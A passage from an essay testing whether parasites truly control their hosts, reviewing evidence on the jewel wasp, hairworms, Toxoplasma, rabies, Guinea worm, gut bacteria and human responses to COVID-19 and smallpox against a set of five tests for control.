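The wasp stings the cockroach twice. The first sting, in the thorax, paralyses the cockroach's front legs for three to five minutes. During that time the wasp pushes her stinger through the soft membrane of its neck and injects venom into its brain and a cluster of nerve cells below the brain. Researchers traced the venom by making it radioactive, and *Parasitoid wasp venom re-programs host behavior through downmodulation of brain central complex* reports that about 80 per cent of it was in the brain and 20 per cent in the lower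 cluster. The main target within the brain is the central complex, a region that regulates walking.

The cockroach first grooms itself for about half an hour. It then becomes sluggish and rarely starts walking on its own. This lasts three to seven days, according to *A Wasp Manipulates Neuronal Activity in the Sub-Esophageal Ganglion*. The cockroach is not paralysed, since it can still fly, swim and turn itself over if it lands on its back. But *Do Quiescence and Wasp Venom-Induced Lethargy Share Common Neuronal Mechanisms in Cockroaches?* reports that a stimulus that would normally make it run now makes it startle briefly at most.

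Meanwhile the wasp breaks off both of the cockroach's antennae and drinks from the stumps. She then pulls on one of the stumps, and the cockroach walks with her to a burrow she has already chosen. There she lays an egg on the cockroach's leg and seals the entrance with leaves and pebbles. The larva hatches about three days later, bites through the skin near the base of the leg and feeds, and the cockroach does nothing to stop it. The larva later turns into a pupa inside the cockroach's abdomen.

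The wasp's second sting shows a kind of feedback that the virus and the fungus seem to lack. The stinger enters the neck at a point that depends on how the two insects are grappling, so it has to reach the brain from a different angle each time, past muscle, air tubes and internal skeleton. A wasp that always pushed the same distance in the same direction would often miss. *Sensory Arsenal on the Stinger of the Parasitoid Jewel Wasp* argues that sense organs on the stinger may help her recognise the brain. *Suppression of host nocifensive behavior by parasitoid wasp venom* treats this as established, but *A perspective on neuroethology*, a recent review, says only that she "may receive" such feedback.

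The wasp also gets feedback on the way to the burrow, because she is holding the cockroach and can tell whether it is coming along. Once it has lost the urge to walk by itself, she steers it using her own legs and eyes. *A Wasp Manipulates Neuronal Activity* describes the wasp as hijacking the prey's "free will", but the venom only stops the cockroach from going anywhere else. There is also no obvious gap in intelligence between the two, since both are insects with small brains.

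### Hairworms and the route to water

Hairworms live in water as adults but grow up inside insects on land. A praying mantis picks one up by eating a smaller insect that carries it. The worm grows in the mantis's gut until it is long and thin, like spaghetti, and the mantis then goes into a pond or stream. Scientific American's *How a Parasitic Worm Forces Praying Mantises to Drown Themselves* describes how the worm wriggles out and breeds there. Water insects eat its young, larger land insects eat the water insects, and the cycle starts again.

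An adult hairworm that comes out on dry land cannot breed, so the parasite benefits when its host enters water. But popular accounts tend to exaggerate what happens to the host. Dowle, Doherty and colleagues (2025) say in *Genomic insights into kin selection and developmental conflict in co-occurring hairworm parasites* that research supports the manipulation but that it is "not nearly as extreme as at times suggested" in the literature. Some hosts survive the worm's departure in the laboratory, but their chances in the wild are probably poor because other animals may eat them once they are in the water. De Vivo (2026) points out in *Open Data and Bioinformatics Reveal Species Misidentification in Chordodes (Phylum Nematomorpha)* that not all hairworms send their hosts into water.

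How the worm does this is mostly unknown. In 2023 Tappei Mishina and colleagues proposed that the worms' ancestors acquired genes from mantises, and that the worms now use those genes to control their hosts. The movement of genes between species other than from parent to offspring is called horizontal gene transfer. Bacteria often become resistant to antibiotics this way, but it is much rarer between animals. According to *Parasitic worms may control minds of insects with 'borrowed' genes* (Wilcox, 2023), the transfer from mantises to worms could be the largest known between two animal species.

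Mishina and colleagues measured which genes were active in worms and mantises before, during and after the manipulation. About 4,500 worm genes changed activity during the manipulation, while the mantis genes showed no distinct change, according to Live Science's *Horrifying parasitic worm snatches its host's genes to control its mind*. The researchers then compared the gene sequences and found 1,420 worm genes that closely resembled mantis genes but not those of other hairworms. BioMed Central's *Horizontal gene transfer explains the origin of parasite molecules that manipulate host* (2023) explains that the genes would not be so alike if the worms had evolved imitations of mantis proteins on their own. The 1,420 genes include some linked to nerve signalling, attraction to light and daily rhythms, according to RIKEN (2023), the Japanese institute that announced the results. Altering attraction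 to light would be useful to the worm if mantises find water by the light it reflects. But nobody has shown what any of these genes does to a mantis.

De Vivo found that Mishina and colleagues had mislabelled their 19 worms as *Chordodes fukuii*. He compared a gene that biologists use to identify species with published sequences, and concluded that the sample contained two other species, *C. formosanus* and *C. japonensis*. He thinks the original results stand, because the worms' gene activity varied with the stage of infection.

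Contamination would be a more serious objection. The worms had been living inside mantises, so some of the mantis-like sequences could in principle have come from scraps of mantis. Contamination has caused this kind of error in other animals. In 2015 researchers reported that a sixth of the genes of a tardigrade, a microscopic eight-legged animal, came from other species, mostly bacteria. *Discovery of a bacteriophage sequence in a mite genome assembly* describes how later studies traced the result to contaminated samples.

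Looking at which genes sit next to the suspect ones is a good way to tell transfer from contamination. *Massive inter-animal horizontal gene transfer contributes to stress tolerance* did this for a fungus gnat with an apparently similar history. More than half of the long stretches of DNA that contained a suspect gene also contained an ordinary fly gene, which would be hard to explain by contamination. Mishina and colleagues worked from RNA, the copies that cells make of active genes, which doesn't show a gene's neighbours. De Vivo is still calling for a reference genome for *Chordodes*, and until that check is done, the transfer remains plausible but unconfirmed.

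A worm may also share its host with others. Dowle and colleagues studied hairworms in cave wētā, large wingless crickets from New Zealand. Ten of 23 infected hosts contained more than one worm, with up to nine in a single host. Some hosts held both mature and immature worms. A mature worm that sends the host into water will probably kill any immature ones, so an immature worm that could delay the trip until it matured would have an advantage. Nobody knows whether hairworms can do this, but Hafer reports in a review of conflicts between parasites that one parasite can alter or completely suppress another's effect on their host's behaviour.

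### Toxoplasma and the fear of cats

*Toxoplasma gondii* is a single-celled parasite that infects many warm-blooded animals but reproduces sexually only in the intestines of cats, which shed it in their faeces. A mouse that swallows it has a short acute infection, and the parasite then forms cysts in the mouse's brain and muscles. If a cat eats the mouse, the parasite can reproduce sexually again. It would therefore benefit greatly if infected mice did not fear cats.

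In 2000 Manuel Berdoy, Joanne Webster and David Macdonald tested rats infected with the parasite Toxoplasma gondii in outdoor pens with a different smell in each corner. Healthy rats avoided the smell of cat, while infected rats did not, and some even seemed to prefer it. In 2007 Ajai Vyas and colleagues reported that infected rodents lost their aversion to cat odour but had normal levels of general anxiety and could still learn to fear other things. This was an impressive example of manipulation, because an ordinary illness would probably not remove one fear and leave the rest alone.

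Boillat, Hammoudi and colleagues (2020) came to a different conclusion in *Neuroinflammation-Associated Aspecific Manipulation of Mouse Predator Fear by Toxoplasma gondii*. They put male mice through a long series of tests five to ten weeks after infection. The tests of anxiety and exploration used between 7 and 30 uninfected mice and between 8 and 37 infected ones. In a raised maze with two walled arms and two open ones, infected mice spent significantly more time on the open arms than uninfected mice did. When an experimenter put a hand into the cage, uninfected mice kept away from it, rattled their tails or tried to bury it, while infected mice went straight up and touched it.

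When bobcat urine was the only odour available, the infected mice were drawn to it, much as in earlier studies. Boillat and colleagues then gave mice a choice of four compartments, each with a different odour: bobcat, fox, guinea pig or the mouse's own. Infected mice left their own compartment more readily than uninfected mice did, but they spent the extra time in the fox and guinea pig compartments and showed no special interest in the bobcat one. They were also more willing to share a space with an anaesthetised rat, a predator of mice. A test using only cat odour could easily make this general loss of fear look like a specific attraction to cats.

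Boillat and colleagues think inflammation is a likely cause of the changes in behaviour. Mice with more cysts had larger changes and higher levels of certain immune signals, and strains of the parasite that produced few cysts had little effect. The researchers mapped the cysts in the brains of five mice and found them scattered widely, in patterns that varied between mice, and not concentrated in the regions that handle fear of predators. They could not tell whether proteins released by the parasite also act on behaviour directly, because the strains unable to release them also produced fewer cysts.

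Another parasite, *Eimeria vermiformis*, offers the strongest comparison against the idea that *Toxoplasma* manipulates its hosts. It lives in the gut of mice, never enters the brain, and passes from mouse to mouse without needing a predator. Boillat and colleagues cite evidence that it too makes mice less wary of predators. *Eimeria* gains nothing when a cat eats its host, so the loss of fear is presumably a by-product of infection, and the same could be true of *Toxoplasma*.

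Studies disagree about how *Toxoplasma* infection affects anxiety in mice. Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Acod1/itaconate axis controls anxiety-like behaviors induced by chronic infection of Toxoplasma gondii*, describe an increase in anxiety-like behaviour in infected mice, whereas Boillat and colleagues found a decrease. The tests may explain part of the disagreement. *Behavioral and Neuropathological Changes After Toxoplasma gondii Ocular Conjunctival Infection* mentions the criticism that mazes and open arenas measure, at best, a preference for dark or enclosed places. Boillat's mice seemed less anxious in the maze but more anxious in an open arena. They avoided the centre of the arena, which looked like anxiety, but a closer look showed that they were exploring the edges.

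In *Mice Infected with Low-Virulence Strains of Toxoplasma gondii Lose Their Innate Aversion*, Ingram, Goodrich and colleagues (2013) found that infected mice lost their aversion to cat urine and did not regain it even after their bodies had cleared most of the parasites. This matters for the question of control because the parasite apparently does not have to keep acting on the mouse. Its effect is more like a head injury that leaves a man reckless than like someone telling him what to do.

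### What counts as manipulation

*Toxoplasma* also exposes a weakness in Poulin's criteria. General recklessness in a mouse is neither complex nor obviously designed, but Boillat and colleagues point out that an unspecific change can still be an adaptation. Recklessness may get a mouse eaten by a fox, in which the parasite cannot breed, but it may also make a cat more likely to eat the mouse. If so, natural selection could favour parasites that make mice reckless, and requiring complexity would exclude a real case of manipulation. Most of the known effects may be as simple. *Comparing mechanisms of host manipulation across* collected 55 genera of parasites reported to make their host easier for the next host to catch, and sorted the changes into just three kinds: moving to a different habitat, becoming more active and becoming less active.

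Poulin's criteria also leave out how the parasite produces its effect. *The Adaptiveness of Host Behavioural Manipulation Assessed Using Tinbergen's Four Questions* (2021) discusses them alongside the four questions that the biologist Niko Tinbergen thought one should ask about any behaviour: how it works, how it develops during an animal's life, what it is for and how it evolved. The review argues for explaining both the mechanism and the evolution. Herbison (2018) found that crucial molecular evidence was still missing for most pairs of parasite and host. Li and Poulin (2025) have since compared which kinds of host genes change their activity during manipulation, in hosts including insects, crustaceans, fish and mammals. These changes may show what the parasite acts on, but they may also be signs of illness.

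The line between manipulation and by-product may not be sharp. *Neural strategies in parasitic manipulation* (2025) suggests that manipulation can evolve from by-products of infection. If an infection happens to make ants wander, and wandering ants spread slightly more spores, natural selection can turn the wandering from a symptom into an adaptation.

Poulin and Maure (2015) complained that research was narrowing to a few favourite pairs of parasite and host, and that researchers were neglecting some basic principles of sound empirical work. Zombie ants and suicidal mantises are favourites because they are so striking, so they are little help in judging how often parasites have comparable effects on their hosts.

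### The five tests applied

Whether natural selection favoured an effect is a separate question from whether the effect amounts to control. The first question matters mainly for the target, which is only one of the five tests.

| Parasite and host | Difference made | Target | Feedback from the host's behaviour | Robustness | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baculovirus in caterpillars | Yes, as the egt experiment shows | Death high on a plant | None known | The effect of egt varies between species | One behaviour |
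| *Ophiocordyceps* in ants | Yes | Death with the jaws locked on a leaf | None known | Little tested | One sequence of behaviour |
| Jewel wasp and cockroach | Yes | A live, docile cockroach in the burrow | Yes, while leading it and probably while stinging | Good against changes of position, and the venom removes most resistance | Narrow, but the wasp chooses the burrow |
| Hairworms in insects | Probably | Host in water | None known | Other parasites may interfere | One behaviour |
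| *Toxoplasma* in mice | Yes | Uncertain, perhaps being eaten by a cat | None known | Varies with the number of cysts | A general loss of caution |

Every parasite in the table influences its host, but only the wasp clearly controls it. The others change the host's behaviour in one direction, usually once in its life, and there is no sign that they correct the result if it goes wrong. Without correction, this doesn't meet the definition of control used here, though an engineer might call it open-loop control. However, few researchers have looked for feedback from the host's behaviour, and they may yet find it in the ant fungus.

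A parasite can do without feedback of its own because it can rely on the host's. A caterpillar climbing a tree uses its own senses and nerves to grip the bark, get round gaps and choose between branches. Ashby's law requires enough different responses to meet the disturbances, but the host can supply them. The virus only has to change where the caterpillar ends up, much as a person who turns up a thermostat leaves the heating to the furnace. Unlike the person, though, the virus can't adjust the setting afterwards.

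The wasp comes closest to the kind of control people would want, because she has a destination in mind, at least in the loose sense Dennett allows, and gets the cockroach there. But she has a brain, so she is a poor example of a mindless system in control. The baculovirus does not bring its host to a destination it has in mind, even in that loose sense, which is what Withers needed a virus to do.

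The hosts are also a problem for her example. Four of the five are insects, and Hinton was asking about things of considerable intelligence. A caterpillar cannot find out that it has a virus, warn other caterpillars or look for a cure, so the virus never faces a host that understands what is happening and tries to prevent it. The mouse is the only mammal in the table, and the effect on it is the least precise of the five. But one mammal is not enough to show that more intelligent animals are harder to control, and mice do not know about parasites either.

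## Whether infections steer people from inside the body

If infections direct people's behavior even though people know about parasites, Withers has the kind of example she needs. Evidence is harder to get for people than for caterpillars, because researchers cannot infect people with a brain parasite to see whether they have more car crashes. Instead, they mostly compare people who already have an infection with people who don't, or test part of the mechanism in animals.

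### Rabies and the fear of water

Few infections change human behaviour as drastically as rabies. The virus usually enters through the bite of an infected animal, most often a dog, and travels along the nerves to the brain. Many patients become agitated and confused. When they try to drink, their throat and chest muscles spasm painfully, and later the sight of water alone can trigger the spasms. Doctors call this hydrophobia, or fear of water. Lian, Hueffer and Weltzin report in *Interactions between the rabies virus and nicotinic acetylcholine receptors* (2022) that rabies kills about 60,000 people a year and that nearly everyone who develops symptoms dies.

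The virus does little visible damage to the brain, so damage alone does not explain the behaviour. *Rabies virus modifies host behaviour through a snake-toxin like region* (Hueffer, Khatri and colleagues, 2017) tested another explanation. One stretch of the protein on the virus's surface resembles toxins found in some snake venoms, which block nicotinic receptors, the molecules through which nerve cells respond to the signalling chemical acetylcholine. The researchers made short copies of that stretch and tested them without the rest of the virus.

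The copies weakened the response of a common type of brain receptor that the researchers had put into frog eggs. They also stopped six of seven roundworms from pumping their throats, which roundworms do only when acetylcholine reaches a nicotinic receptor. Mice given the copies in the fluid around the brain moved about more in unfamiliar surroundings than mice given the same building blocks in scrambled order. A version with one altered building block did not block the receptor or make mice more active.

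The short copies worked only at high concentrations, so the result might not apply to real infections. Hueffer and colleagues answer that the gap between two nerve cells is extremely small. A single virus particle carries about 1,200 molecules of the protein, which in that gap would reach about ten times the concentration used in the mice. This calculation assumes that all of them end up in one gap, but the assumption matters less because the complete outer part of the protein blocked the receptor at a far lower concentration than the short copies did.

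This is still weaker evidence than the experiment on climbing caterpillars, in which researchers removed a gene from a live virus and put it back. Hueffer and colleagues did not infect any mice with a rabies virus that lacked the toxin-like stretch. A mouse running around more is also very different from a dog biting or a patient being unable to drink. *The human alpha7 nicotinic acetylcholine receptor is a host target*, a study of another receptor that the virus binds to, describes how such infections alter behaviour as "poorly understood".

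Natural selection may well have favoured rabies viruses that make dogs aggressive, because the virus is present in saliva and a bite delivers it to a new host. Trouble swallowing would also help the virus spread, by keeping saliva in the mouth. However, *Exploiting hosts and vectors*, a review of how viruses spread, warns that there is little direct evidence that behavioural changes caused by viruses are adaptations.

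The agitation and fear of water that rabies causes in people barely help the virus spread. Doctors have documented person-to-person transmission through transplanted organs and corneas, but have never confirmed a case from a human bite. Because people almost never pass the virus on, natural selection could not have adapted its effects to them. Any such adaptation must have evolved in dogs, bats, foxes and other animals that do pass it on.

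Rabies therefore greatly changes a person's behaviour without bringing the person to any state that helps the virus spread. Nothing suggests that the virus adjusts its effects to what the patient does, and its range is limited to one terrible illness. It does well only on robustness, because intelligence doesn't help the patient resist once symptoms begin. Before then, someone who knows that a dog bite can transmit rabies can wash the wound and get vaccinated, which almost always prevents the disease.

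### Guinea worm and the burning blister

The Guinea worm changes what people do without going near the brain. People swallow its larvae in drinking water, inside tiny water fleas. About a year later, a worm up to a metre long comes out through the skin, often on the leg or foot, and raises a burning blister. The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches All-Time Low* (2026) says sufferers often put the limb in water to relieve the pain. The World Health Organization's *Summary of the Fortieth Meeting of the International Task Force* (2026) adds that contact with water stimulates the worm to release its larvae. It releases hundreds of thousands, according to *The cost-effectiveness of an eradication programme in the end game*, and the cycle starts again when water fleas eat them.

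A man who wades into a pond to cool a burning foot is behaving sensibly. The worm has hurt him, and he does what he would do about any burn. It has not given him a strange new desire, as people imagine a brain parasite would. He wants to be comfortable, and the worm moves him by disturbing that comfort, just as the child in the rubber-band demonstration could lead a weightlifter's hand around a table by disturbing a knot that the weightlifter wanted to keep still.

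The weightlifter could escape by letting go of the band. The sufferer cannot stop caring about the pain, but he can relieve it another way. Once he knows about the larvae, he can cool his foot just as well in a bucket of water as in a pond, then empty the bucket on dry ground, where the larvae die.

The worm does have a kind of feedback, but contact with water affects only when it releases its larvae. Control would require a correction such as the blister burning more fiercely when the man stays on dry land, and there is no sign that this happens. Natural selection presumably favoured releasing larvae in water, because larvae released anywhere else are wasted. It may also have favoured the burning, and an exit low on the body, where people are most likely to get wet. But the burning may just be a side effect of a metre-long worm leaving through the skin.

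There were about 3.5 million cases a year in 1986, when the Carter Center, a charity founded by the former American president Jimmy Carter, took over leadership of the eradication campaign. No drug cures the disease, no vaccine prevents it, and people who have had it do not become immune, so the campaign had to change what people did.

*Progress Toward Eradication of Dracunculiasis (Guinea Worm Disease)*, by Hopkins, Weiss and colleagues, lists the eradication program's methods. Health workers teach people how the worm spreads, supply filters that remove the water fleas, and treat ponds with a chemical that kills the fleas. They also try to keep patients away from water. A case counts as contained only if they find the patient within 24 hours of the worm's appearance and the patient has not entered any water source since then. A volunteer or health worker must also treat the wound until the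 whole worm is out and explain how to avoid contaminating water. A supervisor must confirm all this within a week. Some countries also pay a reward to people who report a worm.

Human cases of Guinea worm fell to 15 in 2024 and 10 in 2025. A WHO press release of November 2026, reprinted by allAfrica, still gives 10 for 2025. For 2026, the Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Wrap-Up #331* (2026) lists one provisional case up to 29 May. The patient was a 29-year-old Ethiopian who had probably caught the worm while gathering wood in the forest, where he often drank unfiltered pond water. Health workers admitted him to a containment centre before the worm began to emerge, so it contaminated no water.

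The same species of worm also infects dogs, cats and baboons, and the campaign has done much worse with them. The Carter Center's figures for 2025 add up to 683 infected animals, slightly more than the year before. Dogs can't understand warnings about larvae, so villagers have to tie them up. The comparison with people is imperfect, because dogs also eat raw fish scraps and don't have wells dug for them. But it suggests that being able to understand an explanation and pass it on is a good defence against this worm.

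That supports Hinton, because people largely freed themselves from the worm once they understood how it worked and acted on it. But the disease is ancient, so this took them a long time. People in affected villages were as intelligent before 1986 as afterwards, but earlier they lacked knowledge of the worm's life cycle and an organisation with hundreds of thousands of trained volunteers to spread that knowledge. The worm has still not been eradicated, and WHO's *Dracunculiasis eradication*, a summary of the situation in 2025, describes the target as feeling "some distance away".

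### Toxoplasma in drivers, students and a birth cohort

People with Guinea worm know that something is wrong with them, but most people infected with *Toxoplasma*, the parasite that makes mice less cautious, never notice it. That would make *Toxoplasma* more disturbing if it changed people. About a third of people carry it, according to *Is Toxoplasma Gondii Infection Related to Brain and Behavior Impairments in Humans?* (Sugden, Moffitt and colleagues, 2016). They catch it from cat faeces, contaminated soil or water, and undercooked meat.

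Much of the research on people began with the Czech biologist Jaroslav Flegr. In 2001 he and his colleagues reported that people infected with *Toxoplasma* had slower reactions. His group then found that infection was more common among people who had been in traffic accidents in Prague, and two Turkish teams later reported similar results. In 2018 Stefanie Johnson and colleagues tested the saliva of about 1,500 American students for antibodies, proteins the immune system makes in response to infection. Students with antibodies to the parasite were 1.4 times as likely as the others to be studying business. Among 197 people at events for entrepreneurs, those with antibodies were 1.8 times as likely to have started their own business.

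The best-known link is with schizophrenia. Sugden and colleagues cite an analysis of 38 studies by Torrey, Bartko and Yolken, which found that the odds of schizophrenia were 2.71 times as high in infected people as in uninfected people. If one in a hundred uninfected people had schizophrenia, between two and three in a hundred infected people would have it. That would be serious for public health, but at least 97 in a hundred infected people would not have the illness.

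Findings on personality are harder to interpret. *Diseases Caused by and Behaviors Associated with Toxoplasma gondii Infection*, a review, reports that infected women tended to be more warm-hearted and trusting, and infected men more suspicious and jealous, than uninfected people of the same sex. *Toxoplasma gondii and suicidal behaviour* describes a study of 1,000 healthy adults in which infected women were more prone to aggression and infected men aged 60 or under were more impulsive in seeking excitement. The parasite might affect men and women differently, but researchers who measure many traits and divide people by sex and age will find some differences by chance. There is also no obvious single outcome that the parasite would promote by making women more trusting and men more jealous.

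Sugden and colleagues tested many of these claims on the same people. They used the Dunedin study, which has followed 1,037 people born in that New Zealand city in 1972 and 1973 since they were three. Of these, 837 provided usable blood samples at age 38, and 236 of those had antibodies to *Toxoplasma*. The researchers compared the infected and uninfected participants on 27 outcomes, including mental illness, criminal convictions, accident claims, personality, intelligence and memory. People who knew the participants well described their personalities, so those personality results did not depend on how participants saw themselves.

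They found very little difference between the two groups. Their personalities were indistinguishable, and the number of accident claims they had made did not differ significantly. Infected participants were no slower in a reaction-time test, averaging 328 milliseconds against 330 for the uninfected. Only a memory test showed a difference that passed the usual statistical threshold. Infected participants remembered 8.8 words out of 15 after a delay, and uninfected participants remembered 9.3. When there is no real effect, about one result in twenty still passes that threshold, so chance alone would produce one or two among the 27 outcomes tested. Eight people in each group had recently attempted suicide, which is a higher rate in the smaller, infected group, but the difference fell just short of the threshold.

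The result is only weak evidence against a link with schizophrenia. Only 24 of the 837 participants had schizophrenia, and eight of those were infected. The odds of having it were 1.31 times as high in the infected group, but with so few cases the true ratio could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.55 to 3.12. That range includes both 1, which would mean no link, and the 2.71 from the 38 studies. Schizophrenia was also more common among the participants without usable blood results, so the comparison left out a disproportionate share of the cases. The finding on reaction times is a stronger challenge to Flegr because it doesn't depend on a few rare cases.

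Even where there is a link, the parasite may not be its cause. A third factor, called a confounder, can make two things go together when neither causes the other. In the Dunedin study, 21.6 per cent of infected participants had a driving conviction, compared with 14.9 per cent of uninfected participants, which makes the odds about 1.6 times as high. But men were more likely than women to be infected, and men generally get more driving convictions. When Sugden and colleagues allowed for sex and for time spent in New Zealand, the odds were only 1.30 times as high, which could easily be chance. Johnson's business students might likewise differ from other students in how much they had travelled or how well cooked they liked their steak.

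The behaviour could also lead to the infection, which is called reverse causation. A man who ignores speed limits may also ignore advice about undercooked pork. The Dunedin study could not have ruled this out even if it had found strong links, because the researchers tested blood only at age 38, while the accident claims went back to age 21. A better study would test blood early and then follow people over time. Kristoffer Burgdorf and colleagues came closer to this in 2019 with stored samples from Danish blood donors. Infected people had about one and a half times the odds of schizophrenia that uninfected people had, and the link became stronger when the researchers counted only infections that came before the diagnosis. So reverse causation probably does not explain the whole link, though confounding still might.

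Even if *Toxoplasma* does cause some cases of schizophrenia or make some drivers reckless, this would not help it reproduce, because it can reproduce sexually only in cats, and cats do not eat people today. Some biologists point out that leopards and other big cats ate many of our ancestors, so making people less cautious might once have helped the parasite. Any loss of caution could also be a side effect of whatever the parasite does in mice.

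*Toxoplasma* may make a difference to some people, which is one of the five tests, but it fails the other four. There is no evidence that it gets feedback from what an infected person does. Any effects on ordinary behaviour are so small that researchers need hundreds of people to look for them and still disagree about what they have found, so the parasite would be too unreliable to steer any one person.

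### More company after a flu injection

Influenza would seem to benefit more from changing people's behaviour, because it spreads from person to person. It can spread before its host feels ill, so a strain that made people more sociable for a day or two would infect more people. In 2010 Chris Reiber and colleagues tested this idea without infecting anyone, by asking 36 people to record their social contacts before and after a flu vaccination. The participants met more people, and in larger groups, in the two days after the injection than in the two days before.

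Since the researchers compared each person with themselves, the result can't be due to sociable people being keener on vaccination. But they didn't give a second group a dummy injection. If many participants had their injection on a Thursday, the weekend would be enough to explain the result. Participants may also have put off meeting people until they felt protected.

The usual flu injection contains killed virus or pieces of it, which cannot multiply or spread. The study could therefore show at most that the body's response to viral proteins makes people seek company. That response might have evolved to benefit the person, who may soon need care. Even the first test, showing that the virus makes a difference, has not been met. That would take a larger trial with placebo injections, in which neither the participants nor the researchers know who received the vaccine.

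### Gut bacteria and cravings

The last candidates are the trillions of bacteria always present in the human gut. Different kinds do well on different foods, and Alcock, Maley and Aktipis (2014), in *Is eating behavior manipulated by the gastrointestinal microbiota?*, argue that natural selection should therefore favour bacteria that influence what their host eats. The bacteria might cause cravings for the foods they live on or for foods that harm their competitors, or they might make the host miserable until it eats what suits them. Alcock and colleagues suggest several ways this could happen, including toxins that alter mood, changes to taste receptors, and signals along the vagus nerve, which connects the gut to the brain.

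In 2018 Katerina Johnson and Kevin Foster argued that natural selection would usually work against gut bacteria that manipulate their hosts. If one strain spends part of its energy on a chemical that makes its host want sugar, every other sugar-eating strain in the gut gets a share of the sugar without making the chemical. Those strains can put all their energy into growing, so they crowd out the one that causes the craving. The argument applies to the human gut because many strains compete there. It applies less well to a virus that fills a caterpillar with its own close relatives, because those relatives all help manipulate the host and all benefit.

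Johnson and Foster accept that gut bacteria affect behaviour, but think the effects are more likely to be by-products than a way of controlling the host. Bacteria release many substances as they live and grow, and some of these act on nerves or hormones. Animals have also lived with gut bacteria throughout their evolution, so their bodies may have come to depend on some of those substances.

The evidence from people is too limited to settle the question. *Human Gut Microbiota*, a review, mentions a small study in which obese adults had fewer cravings after taking probiotics, which are live bacteria taken for their supposed health benefits, but it calls a change in their food preferences an "untested possibility". *Dysregulated eating behaviour and microbiota-based interventions targeting eating disorders and food addiction* makes a stronger claim that bacteria can increase cravings, but the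 experiments on food choice that it describes used fruit flies. In one, flies received gut microbes from another species for ten generations and came to prefer a smell that they had disliked and that attracts the other species. This suggests that microbes can change what a fly likes, but not that they evolved to do so, and there is no comparable result for people.

The same review also describes a feedback loop, much like a thermostat's, that looks more like control. When food reaches the gut, the common bacterium *E. coli* multiplies. Once its growth levels off, its proteins stimulate the release of two gut hormones that reduce appetite. The host then eats less, so less food reaches the bacteria.

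We cannot tell from such a loop which party controls the other. The bacteria might be limiting the host's meals, although it is not obvious why they would benefit from less food. Or the host's body may have evolved to use the bacteria to measure how much it has eaten. Johnson and Foster's argument makes the second explanation more likely, because that explanation does not require the bacteria to gain anything from the signal. If it is right, the bacteria do not control a woman who stops eating because she feels full, just as a fuel gauge does not control a driver who stops filling the tank.

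## Pandemics, pests and crops that people respond to

Most people who stayed at home in the spring of 2020 did not have the coronavirus and were trying not to catch it. If the virus controlled them, it did so through what they had heard about it and what their governments told them to do, rather than from inside their bodies, as rabies or a gut bacterium would.

### How far people cut their contacts

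On 23 March 2020 the British government told people to stay at home. Over the next four days, Jarvis, Van Zandvoort and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the impact of physical distance measures on the transmission of COVID-19*, asked 1,356 adults to list everyone they had touched or spoken with in person the day before. They listed 2.8 people on average, 74 per cent fewer than the 10.8 in a survey from before the pandemic. *Evolving social contact patterns during the COVID-19 crisis in Luxembourg* found a fall of 82 per cent in Luxembourg, and cites falls of 86 per cent in Wuhan and 88 per cent in Shanghai.

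Whether an epidemic grows depends on its reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects. Suppose each case infects three others. If people then cut their contacts by 70 per cent, and infections fall in proportion, each case infects

3 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.9

others. Below 1, the epidemic shrinks. After ten rounds of infection, the number of new cases is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

or about 35 per cent of the starting level. Ten rounds of tripling would have multiplied it by 59,049, if the virus had not run out of people to infect first.

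Jarvis and colleagues estimated that the British reproduction number fell from 2.6 to 0.62. At that rate, new infections would fall to less than 1 per cent of their starting level after ten rounds of infection. The estimate assumed that each contact was as likely to pass on the virus as before. This may be too optimistic, because more than half of the remaining contacts were at home, where people spend hours together. But even if the reproduction number had started at 3.6, the same fall in contacts would have brought it below 1. In Luxembourg, the reproduction number did drop below 1 shortly after lockdown.

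So people's response worked against the coronavirus. Infected caterpillars that climb and Guinea worm patients who enter ponds help their parasites to spread, but a person who stays at home gives the coronavirus nobody new to infect. If natural selection has given the virus a target, it is more infections, so a coronavirus that controlled people would have made them meet more often.

### Fear and government orders

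People seem to have stayed at home mainly because of the virus, rather than because governments ordered them to. Goolsbee and Syverson's *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* compares similar US businesses in the same area but under different local orders. Customer traffic fell by 60 percentage points overall, and the orders explained only 7 of those. People started staying away before the orders came, stayed away more where more people had died, and switched from busy shops to quieter ones. The pattern was similar in Japan, where the government could only ask people to stay at home. *Japan's voluntary lockdown* estimates that the declaration of an emergency reduced outings by 8.5 per cent, a small part of the total fall.

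Lockdown orders mattered more in some places. *Associations between COVID-19 Pandemic, Lockdown Measures and Human Mobility* describes a study of India in which movement dropped sharply one day after the lockdown began. *Economics and economists during the COVID-19 pandemic* also warns that voluntary and imposed changes are hard to tell apart, and that people would probably not have locked themselves down without being told to.

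A longer Dutch study, *Disentangling enforced and voluntary behaviour change during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Bussemakers, Giardina and de Bruin, 2026), separates voluntary from enforced changes better than most. It followed seven kinds of behaviour, some until the end of 2023. When more people were in hospital with covid, the Dutch kept further from friends, got tested more and went out less, even after the researchers allowed for the rules in force. Closing bars, theatres and shops also greatly reduced visits to them. Handwashing hardly changed.

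Bussemakers and colleagues had to allow for an effect in the other direction in their movement data, because going out less also reduces hospital admissions. This is a feedback loop of the kind Wiener and Ashby described, with people as the regulator. They get information about the danger, act to reduce it, and relax when it falls. The virus is the disturbance. It moved people as the child in Powers's demonstration moved the weightlifter's finger, but unlike the child, it had no goal for where they went.

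The coronavirus affected people's behaviour more as a blizzard does than as a robber does. A defender of Withers might answer that a robber who says "your money or your life" controls his victim, even though the victim decides to hand over the wallet. The coronavirus also left people with two bad options. In a simulation in *The unequal effects of the health–economy trade-off during the COVID-19 pandemic*, greater fear of infection halved the number of deaths but raised unemployment by 40 per cent. But the robber wants the wallet and would have tried something else if his victim had refused. The virus gained nothing from the closed theatres and had no other threat to turn to. A blizzard can also shut a city for a week, and nobody thinks it controls the residents.

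### Smallpox and a missing influenza virus

People have eradicated some viruses rather than just avoiding them. Smallpox killed about three in ten people who caught it, and hundreds of millions in the twentieth century alone. In 1967 the World Health Organization began an intensive campaign against it. Health workers looked for cases, isolated the patients and vaccinated everyone around them. When refugees brought the disease back to Bangladesh in 1972, after two years without it, health workers eliminated it there again. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977.

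The smallpox campaign meets all five tests for control, or nearly all. It had a target of zero cases, found out where cases remained, and corrected for wars and migrations. But smallpox was unusually easy to eradicate, because it infected only people, its rash was hard to miss, and one vaccination protected for years. The only other disease that people have eradicated is rinderpest, which killed cattle.

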